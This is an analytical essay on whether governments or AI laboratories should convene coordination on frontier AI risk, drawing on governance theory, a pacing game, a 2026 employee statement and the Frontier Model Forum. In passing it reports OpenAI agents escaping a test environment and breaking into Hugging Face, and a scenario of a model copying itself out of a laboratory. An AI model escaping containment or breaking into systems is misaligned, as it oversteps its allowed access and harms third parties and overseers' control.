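# Government as convenor on frontier AI risk, and the limits of private governance

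## Convening, coordination and private governance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies laboratories, and the dangers they discuss include help with biological or cyber attacks, and systems that act outside human control. A laboratory can reduce some of these risks by being careful itself, but others depend on what its rivals do. If it holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases an equivalent one a month later, the delay makes people little safer. Reducing such risks requires rivals, public agencies, outside experts and foreign states to talk, and sometimes to agree. People disagree about who should bring them together. Some think only a government can, others think laboratories can organise themselves, and a third group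 wants the state to license private regulators and leave day-to-day regulation to them.

### The parties and the tasks

The laboratories hold the models and most of the knowledge about them. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test those models with whatever access a laboratory grants. Industry bodies bring competitors together; the best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded in 2023. Government AI institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier AI for the state. Regulators can make binding rules or punish breaches, and they include the antitrust agencies, which work to stop competitors from colluding. Foreign states matter because companies elsewhere, above all in China, also build advanced systems, and one country's regulator has limited power over them. Mengesha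 (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society, and observes that no single actor has authority across all these domains.

Discussions of who should "lead" on AI risk tend to conflate several different jobs. A convenor brings together the parties to a problem, sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. The British government did this in November 2023, when it brought other governments (including China's), AI laboratories and researchers to Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety.

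Coordination means that parties adjust their actions to one another. It may follow from a meeting or happen without one. Mengesha reports that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its own required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This would be one company adjusting to another, though the result would be less protection.

Standard-setting means deciding what counts as safe enough. So far each laboratory has done much of this for itself in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic uses "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" for roughly the same idea. Verification means checking a claim against the facts, as AISI does when it tests a laboratory's model before release.

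Enforcement attaches a cost to falling short. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, point to a case already under way: tort law imposes a duty of reasonable care, and plaintiffs are suing AI developers over self-harm that they say chatbots facilitated. (Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and the two of them argue for licensed private verifiers, so they have a position in this debate.)

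An actor that does one of these jobs well may be unable to do another. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) lists the functions of regulation as making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. It treats convening separately, as part of "orchestration", which covers the ways a state can convene, support and steer other actors who then do the regulating. On this view, a government can be a useful convenor without writing or enforcing any rules, and a private body can write good rules that nobody has to follow.

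### The range of private governance

Private governance means rules, standards and checks that companies or non-governmental bodies make and run. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, classify it by how far the state is involved. In self-regulation, actors outside the legislature make policy without political intervention, though a private certifier may check the result. In regulated self-regulation, private actors still make the policy, but within a framework that legislation sets. In co-regulation, public and private actors write the rules jointly. A frontier safety framework that no law requires is self-regulation. If a statute obliges a laboratory to publish and follow such a framework, the framework becomes regulated self-regulation, even if its text stays the same.

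Private bodies backed by public power are at the far end of the spectrum. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit membership organisation, regulates thousands of American stockbroking firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawyers call this a self-regulatory organisation. The closest AI proposal is the independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by government to certify that a developer meets set safety outcomes.

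Abbott and Snidal classify schemes more finely in *The Governance Triangle* (2009), placing each one on a triangle whose corners are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They use "NGO" for every private actor except the firms that a scheme regulates, so trade unions, student groups and some investors count. The larger a group's share in running a scheme, the closer the scheme sits to that group's corner. The triangle has seven zones: three where one group dominates, three where two groups share control, and a central one where all three do.

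The examples come from labour, human rights and the environment. Germany's Blue Angel eco-label is in the state corner. The firm corner includes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a response to the Bhopal disaster, and the NGO corner includes the Rugmark label against child labour in carpet-making. Firms and NGOs run the Forest Stewardship Council together. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds is in the middle. Abbott and Snidal find that states and intergovernmental organisations ran almost all regulation of this kind before 1985. NGO schemes and corporate codes multiplied from the mid-1980s, and joint schemes followed.

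On Abbott and Snidal's map, a frontier AI laboratory's own framework belongs in the firms' corner, as does the Frontier Model Forum. A licensed verifier would sit on the side shared by states and NGOs, because government would define the outcomes and private bodies other than the developers would design and run the tests. Abbott and Snidal found that zone "virtually empty", with an environmental standard for computers and a UN-sponsored code for institutional investors as their only examples. This suggests that licensed verification has fewer close precedents than private governance as a whole, but it is not an objection to the idea, because the map leaves out much domestic regulation, including that of stockbroking.

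The triangle shows who governs, but not whether the governance works. Some corporate codes in the firms' corner were largely symbolic attempts to avert regulation, and critics exposed several as shams. Abbott and Snidal also stress that private schemes have to compete for authority. These schemes need consumers, investors or business customers to reward firms for complying, and Abbott and Snidal judge that pressure to be weaker and less certain than state action. They recommend more orchestration by states and intergovernmental bodies, but expect only modest gains even then.

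### The shadow of hierarchy

Private schemes do sometimes hold, and political scientists' standard explanation for many of those cases is the shadow of hierarchy, the credible prospect that the state will impose rules if private parties fail to agree or comply. The idea grew out of the work of Fritz Scharpf, who argued in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994) that the modern world has more coordination than markets, communities or chains of command can plausibly explain. He looked at negotiations within existing structures, such as a hierarchical organisation or a network of cooperative relationships. The parties are free to settle matters among themselves, but where they have a superior, they know that the superior may settle matters for them, as a government may for private parties.

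Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that the shadow of hierarchy can be an inducement as well as a threat, for instance when public authorities officially recognise an industry's agreement. They also point out that companies weigh how likely legislators are to act and what the law would look like if they did. An alarming bill with no chance of passing therefore puts little pressure on them.

In the best-known test, *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert studied the European paper and PVC plastic industries to see whether voluntary environmental agreements need government behind them, both to come about and to work. The threat of legislation did prompt the industries to regulate themselves. Once they had avoided legislation, however, the threat weakened and the two industries performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives.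 This is a problem for anyone relying on voluntary promises, because companies are under less pressure to keep a promise than they were to make it.

A credible threat to legislate may not be enough to make self-regulation work either. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by combinations of road, rail and water. The industry saw the European Commission's threat to legislate as very credible, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process. According to the theory, self-regulation should have succeeded under these conditions, but the threat did not have the predicted effect. One case does not refute the theory, but it is a reason not to assume that a credible threat will produce successful self-regulation.

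Drawing on the theory of delegation, Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that the more complex the technology in a policy area, the less a government can control whoever it has delegated to. Frontier AI seems close to the worst case.

Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, studied places where political institutions are too weak to make and enforce binding rules. They argued that researchers had overlooked "functional equivalents" to the shadow of hierarchy, the threat that the state will impose rules itself. An earlier version, *Governance Without Government* (2009), names three: the shadows of anarchy, the market and community. Roughly, people may cooperate because they fear having no rules at all, losing customers, or losing their peers' respect. These equivalents matter for AI mainly across borders, where there is no world government to legislate.

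### When talk is enough and when it is not

A small game shows why it matters which of these pressures is present. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured what real laboratories stand to gain or lose. Two laboratories each choose to pace or to race. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one paces, it gets 0 and the racer gets 3.

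Here both laboratories prefer joint pacing to everything else, including winning a race alone, but each may race because it doubts that the other will pace. Let p be the probability that a laboratory assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing then yields 4p on average, and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is the better choice only when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each party will cooperate if it is confident enough that the others will. A laboratory that raises its estimate of p from 60% to 70% will switch from racing to pacing, even though its preferences haven't changed. A meeting that builds confidence can therefore be enough to bring about joint pacing without fines or inspections.

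The more rivals a laboratory has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will pace. Suppose it has five, and a single defector would leave the others as badly placed as the lone pacer above. If each rival is 90% likely to pace and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. That is below the 2/3 needed, so the agreement fails. At 95% each, the chance is 0.77 and the agreement holds. The break-even point is about 92%. But if the five would either all pace or all defect, because they had watched one another make the same promise in the same room, 90% for each would mean 90% for the group. A convenor can therefore help without making any single laboratory more trustworthy.

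Mengesha cites supporting evidence from experiments. In climate games where players must jointly pay enough to avert a catastrophe, cooperation collapses when they are unsure where the threshold lies or what would happen if it were crossed, even among players who understand the stakes and prefer to cooperate. Mengesha argues that players who are unsure what the others will do expect less of the group, and so contribute less. Mengesha mainly proposes sharing information, through a public registry in which laboratories and agencies file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies.

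If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while pacing still yields 4p. Since p cannot exceed 1, racing is always better by at least 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from joint restraint but each has a reason to break it whatever the other does. Talk cannot help, because even a laboratory certain that its rival will pace does better by racing.

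A penalty for racing can change the game. Suppose racing carries an expected penalty F, equal to the chance of detection times the fine. Pacing is then the better choice when p is greater than 2 − F. If F is below 1, no degree of confidence that the rival will pace is enough. If F is between 1 and 2, the game becomes an assurance problem again, and if F is above 2, pacing is better whatever the rival does.

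| What one laboratory gets | Original payoffs | Bigger prize for racing alone | Bigger prize, expected penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, its rival paces | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| It paces, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence at which pacing pays | above 2/3 | none | above 1/2 |

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so verification matters as much as the size of the fine. An expected penalty of 1.5 requires a fine of 3 if inspectors catch half of all racers, and 7.5 if they catch one in five. The same calculation applies whoever imposes the penalty, so customers could in principle deter racing as a regulator would, provided that they find out about it and care enough to leave.

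Abbott and Snidal make a similar distinction within regulation in general. Technical standards address coordination problems, where the incentive to join grows as others join, while regulation proper addresses prisoner's dilemmas, where that incentive does not grow. In an example from Hadfield and Freedman, American railway companies could settle time zones and track gauges among themselves because a railway that ignored the common standard mostly hurt itself.

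Much of the disagreement between the camps is about which game the laboratories are playing, and the game may change as the commercial prize grows. Mengesha's account allows for both games. In it, transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but private returns also favour speed and first-mover advantage, which is how a prisoner's dilemma starts. Convening and enforcement solve different problems but can complement each other. If a laboratory has five rivals, each 90% likely to pace, and a lone racer gets the bigger prize, no meeting can save the agreement without a penalty. With an expected penalty of 1.5, the laboratory needs only a better-than-even chance that all five rivals will pace, and that chance is 0.59. The same penalty fails if each rival is only 80% likely to pace, because the chance that all five do so drops to 0.33. Somebody then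 has to raise the fine, improve detection or convene the laboratories again.

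## The case that governments are hard to replace

Those who think governments are hard to replace argue that some frontier AI risks will fall only if parties who distrust one another meet and agree. They say bringing these parties together takes six powers: making parties worse off if they stay away, letting rivals talk without legal risk, holding and sharing classified information, speaking to other states, turning an agreement into law, and claiming to act for the public. Private bodies either lack these powers or depend on a state for them, so a private convenor would find the job hard, though not impossible, to do alone.

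### Distrust among the laboratories

More than a thousand employees of the laboratories described the problem in "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement published on 28 July 2026 and reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need to buy time, but they write that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't yet exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools so that slowing down becomes an option, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

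Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI also helped to shape the wording, citing its chief executive, Sam Altman. On launch day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when the blogger Simon Willison wrote about the statement.

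Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. But in a tally that Mowshowitz reprints, Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore better evidence of what prominent researchers think than of what staff across the companies think.

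Laboratories may also find it convenient to say that only a government can act, since that excuses them from acting first. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. So a laboratory can slow down alone for a while. The signatories doubt that any of them can sustain a slowdown while the others continue, and a short pause after an embarrassing breach doesn't show whether they are right.

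Seventy signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir also saved. They disagree about who should do the convening. John Schulman, chief scientist of the laboratory Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government gets involved. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic thinks an elected government would have "a crucial role to play in administering this coordination", and Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wants binding regulation now. An anonymous OpenAI employee wants an international effort with no ties to any individual country or organisation, which seems to rule out the US government as convenor. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed with mixed feelings because he is wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because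 he would rather people planned one than improvised it in a crisis.

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, thinks coordination among American laboratories is feasible and perhaps straightforward, and is much more afraid of an arms race with China. If Zhao is right, the case for government rests mainly on its ability to deal with other states. Jeff Klingner of Google writes that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the laboratories see that the others also want to slow down. He is describing an assurance problem, which a public letter can help address without any government.

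Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that AI will wipe out humanity, thought the statement too soft. He suspects that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incidents, while signatories have in mind machines that could displace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. Any convenor would face the same problem once the parties had to define what they were slowing down and when.

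### Six powers

One missing laboratory can undo an agreement. In the game with five rivals, a laboratory will pace only if it thinks the chance that all five will pace is above two-thirds. Suppose it is certain that four will, but the fifth did not attend the meeting and seems at most 50% likely to pace. The chance that all five will pace is then at most 50%, so the laboratory should race.

Mowshowitz noted that xAI, SpaceX's AI laboratory, was missing from the employees' statement. Two months later the White House convened technology leaders, and SpaceX was among the companies that signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The comparison is loose, since employees signed the statement and companies signed the accord. But the government also has other ways to influence a company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a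 law firm briefing, describes an accord with no formal enforcement mechanism alongside a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation, which the firm expects to compel testimony and documents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them, including a 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor. An industry body could expel a member that did not take part, but the laboratory could keep training models.

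Competing AI companies also need to know that they won't be taken to court for talking to each other. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Current and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* think existing law leaves room for genuine safety work, although it is less clear that official guidance would cover agreements on the pace of development. Whoever is right about the law, an industry body cannot promise companies that they won't be prosecuted.

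OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes the fullest case about secrets and foreign governments. It lists US government capabilities that "no private company can replicate": access to classified intelligence, expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, secure computing environments, and the ability to coordinate with international partners. For example, an evaluator without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right.

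Parts of this list are less exclusive to government than OpenAI suggests. Later in the same blueprint, the company would let CAISI, the US government's AI institute, get its classified computing from commercial providers. It also asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly, and wants national security agencies to supply it with people and data. If CAISI needs all this, the "unique capabilities" belong to the federal government as a whole, and CAISI, which would do the work, has to get them from others much as a private body would.

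OpenAI also makes a democratic argument, writing that no single laboratory, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI. Still, it would give the government only modest powers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had the staff, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. The blueprint describes how a company would like to be regulated, and it supports a government that gathers information much more than one that makes decisions.

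Hadfield and Freedman distinguish a technical deficit (governments know too little about AI) from a democratic deficit (companies choose values on everyone else's behalf). Private bodies can help with the first, but Hadfield and Freedman think only government can fix the second. A private standard represents only the members of the body that wrote it and binds only those who opt in, so a careless company can stay out and undercut its more careful competitors. Government can set a minimum standard for everyone. It can also settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, and until it does, insurers have no good way to price the risk.

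Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac survey of more than 1,500 American adults, in which nearly 70% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This shows demand for government action, but not that people would trust the government's decisions. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of a federal task force on AI, claimed a public mandate in October when he said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). But he can claim that mandate only from Americans, and people elsewhere face many of the same risks.

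### Borrowed powers

Private bodies exercise some of these powers, usually because a state has delegated them. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose fire codes have legal force because state fire marshals adopt them into law. They also describe ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet names, as acting under delegation from the US government. That is out of date, since the government ended its contract with ICANN in 2016 and ICANN has continued to operate without one.

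ICANN is a partial counterexample, since a private body can keep working after the state that supported it steps back. But ICANN runs a common standard, like the railways' track gauges, so a network that left would mostly cut itself off from the others, whereas a laboratory that left a pacing agreement might gain by leaving.

These cases also show that private bodies have replaced the state in much of the day-to-day work of governing several industries. Replacing the state as the source of those bodies' authority is much harder, and the argument from six powers supports only this second claim.

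The laboratories disagree about whether government should be able to block a model's release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that either a government agency or authorised private organisations test models for four kinds of severe risk. Government would keep the power to block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks. OpenAI would also use private assessors, certified by CAISI, but would let the developer decide whether to release the model.

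Government is also less unified than the argument tends to assume. In the United States, the president can invite company leaders and declassify secrets, but Congress makes the law, and the FTC and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law. California can pass an AI safety law, but it cannot exempt a laboratory from federal antitrust law or commit the country to an agreement with China. An American official who convenes the laboratories will hold some of the six powers and have to ask others in government for the rest.

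Combining these powers in one place can also make laboratories less willing to disclose problems. Clayton wants dialogue with them to be "candid and comprehensive", as MeriTalk reported, and his task force is working on protocols for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, leads the task force's law enforcement committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. His agency is also investigating several AI companies. A laboratory deciding how much to disclose must consider that its warning may reach its investigators, and it might tell more to a convenor with no power to punish it.

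### What a convenor can do without

Almost all of the six powers Hadfield and Freedman list are ones a regulator uses, and a convenor who only wants rivals to talk can do without several of them.

Mengesha's proposal for a registry of emergency plans starts from a familiar problem with public goods. If one laboratory slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve, it alone bears the burden while everybody benefits, so laboratories all do too little. They have triggers for their own safeguards, but no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another and no agreed way to raise the alarm. In one of his scenarios, a model copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. The laboratory might want to keep the copy running to trace it, while the cloud provider hosting it plans to shut it down at once. At present they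 might discover this conflict only during the emergency.

Under the proposal, an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep the registry, and some of his proposed rewards for good plans need a state, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. He also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own triggers were met.

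Mengesha thinks the minimum version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises to start, and he allows that a consortium of laboratories could be one starting point. But his precedents mostly involve governments. American agencies convene the operators of critical infrastructure, and international rules oblige countries to report health emergencies quickly. He also acknowledges that a registry could be misused. Companies might file plans they don't intend to carry out, or press for a narrow set of scenarios, and officials might use the process to expand their jurisdiction.

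In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories on 3 September 2026 to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five American lawmakers, who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, want the laboratories to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it. They argue that the laboratories should act first because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act, but that the framework would not replace state, federal or international action.

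Lawmakers asked private parties to begin without legislation, which complicates the view that a government has to convene. Amodei, who wants more government power, shares their worry about timing, since Congress can take several years to act. A government's power is of little help to a convenor if the government won't use it in time. But the companies' request for an antitrust exemption suggests that they don't expect to finish the work without the state, unless Hanley and Rao are right about their motives.

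| Power | Can a government lend it? | Does a convenor need it? | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making absence costly | Partly, by requiring companies to join a private body | Only if some important party would otherwise stay away | Evidence about who turns up |
| Letting rivals talk without legal danger | Yes, by statute or, less securely, by official guidance | Probably for talks on pace, perhaps not for sharing safety methods | Evidence about the law and how far it deters talks |
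| Holding and sharing classified information | Yes, through security clearances | Only where the risk can't be shown from open sources | Evidence about the particular risk |
| Speaking to other states | Barely, though private envoys can prepare the ground | Only for agreements between states | Mostly the meaning of a state commitment |
| Turning an agreement into law | No, though lawmakers can adopt private rules | No, but the parties may want it before they sign | The meaning of law |
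| Claiming to act for the public | Partly, through a licence or formal mandate | Less than a regulator does | A view of legitimacy, plus evidence of what people accept |

The claims about law and about speaking for a state are close to true by definition. A rule that binds companies that never agreed to it needs public authority, and only a government can commit its country. Most of the other claims could turn out to be false. For example, if large customers refused to buy from laboratories that stayed away from a private forum, staying away would cost laboratories sales even without government involvement. If the Justice Department issued clear guidance on pacing, rivals could discuss it without a public official present, although they would still be relying on the government's guidance.

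The power to make law matters most if the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, where talks won't secure cooperation without a penalty for defecting. A private body can penalise its own members, but it cannot easily penalise a laboratory that never joined unless a state backs it.

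## The case for laboratories organising themselves

People who want laboratories to handle AI risk themselves disagree about whether the laboratories need to coordinate. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on X that each laboratory can keep its own models safe. He is relying on customers and courts to discipline each one. John Schulman, who wants laboratories to design pacing mechanisms before government gets involved, thinks they need to coordinate and is relying on them to restrain one another. According to The Decoder, he saw the employees' statement mainly as a way to build shared awareness of the need to coordinate.

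### Zuckerberg's argument from incentives

Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly thinks companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also thinks companies face "significant liability" for harm. As evidence, he said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same.

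Zuckerberg supports outside scrutiny of AI laboratories. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asking for more of them. He also wants laboratories to use most of their computing power for serving people rather than for AI that improves itself, and says Meta has committed to this.

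Laboratories have a real incentive to prevent harm to their customers, but a much weaker one when the victim is someone else. An agent that helps its user break into a hospital's computers is well aligned from that user's point of view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking an internal test, so they were not acting on a customer's request.

Courts and legislatures create the liability that is supposed to cover those other victims, so this half of the argument already relies on government. Liability also works badly for the largest harms. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants a supervised industry regulator, argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that laboratories will discount the cost of a catastrophe because they couldn't pay for it. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would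 bear at most a fifth of the cost.

The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back a consumer product for its own reasons. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would hold back research that might put it ahead of everyone else, which is what advocates of pacing worry about.

### Knowledge, speed and reach

Laboratories know things about their models that officials don't. Details of training and safety tests are often trade secrets, and Thomas adds that some of this knowledge exists only in employees' heads. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret the details. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt whether CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest systems properly.

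This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that the hacking skills of the latest models should not have come as a surprise. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. The researchers didn't need a laboratory's secrets to make that forecast, so a better-staffed government institute could have made it too.

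Companies can often act faster than a legislature, though their lawyers slow them down. The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to set up information sharing, but its members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025.

Industry groups can also work across borders without a treaty. After the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote the use of freely downloadable models in cyber defence. The Abu Dhabi company G42 joined within days, according to The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026). SpaceX is also a member, although its laboratory, xAI, had stayed out of the Forum. Industry groups can therefore recruit companies that other groups miss, but they do so for their own purposes. Nvidia sells chips used to run such models, and the alliance's aims don't include slowing AI development.

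An industry body would also be independent of elections, so it needn't follow swings in a government's position. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that safety warnings were a "hoax", and at the end of the month he convened laboratory leaders at the White House after OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts. But companies change leaders and priorities too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body in July and stopped running Google's AI work in August.

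### How the Frontier Model Forum works

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Those six were still its only members in June 2026, so it had no Chinese or European developer. The Forum is funded by industry and has the tax status of an American trade association, but its policy is not to lobby. Meserole says it has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

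Its main achievement is the information-sharing agreement. Every member signed, after the Forum had spent a year working out the scope with their experts and lawyers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
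- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and information about who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's ability to act autonomously

If Google's staff found a prompt that made its model explain how to culture a pathogen, for example, they could send it to OpenAI, which could test its own models before an attacker did. The exchange is voluntary and confidential, and the Frontier Model Forum's legal arrangements are meant to protect trade secrets and keep members within antitrust law. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* sees the privacy as an advantage, because a company's lawyers and press officers may let researchers tell rivals about findings they would never approve for publication.

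The same commenter notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see whether or how anyone would enforce it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has made their models safer. It gives no figures or named cases, so readers can't tell whether members are sharing their most embarrassing discoveries or only the routine ones.

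The Forum's mandate also covers sharing information with governments and others, but the exchange it has built is between members. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to set up more channels, including some with governments. The Forum wants the state's help even with information-sharing, its central function. In a brief of May 2026, it called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share. Meserole told Congress that companies need guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to exchange, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public.

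The Forum also publishes technical reports and advice on good practice. One of its recent briefs covers the security of AI agents, as does Meserole's testimony. He suggests that in risky uses, no agent should have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world at the same time. Members can ignore such advice because the Forum has no legal authority over them, and it cannot make anyone join.

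### Working cases of cooperation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results in August in parallel reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more and got more wrong.

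The companies tested each other's models voluntarily, and each learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed. But the models were already on sale, and each company chose what to test. The goodwill between them was also limited. Shortly before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

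Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has since proposed that laboratories test one another's models before release. That would catch problems earlier, but it would also show a competitor the product before customers saw it.

Rival laboratories have found it easier to cooperate against those who copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Laboratories distil their own models but object when others do so without permission. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, especially from China, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. An unnamed source told the reporters that US officials estimate such copying costs billions of dollars in annual profit.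 Copying is also a safety concern because the student can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

Each laboratory gains by catching copiers, even if its rivals gain as well, so this cooperation is more like a shared security service than a sacrifice. It may also make wider cooperation harder, because the Chinese developers whom the members are trying to shut out are among those who would have to join any worldwide agreement on pacing.

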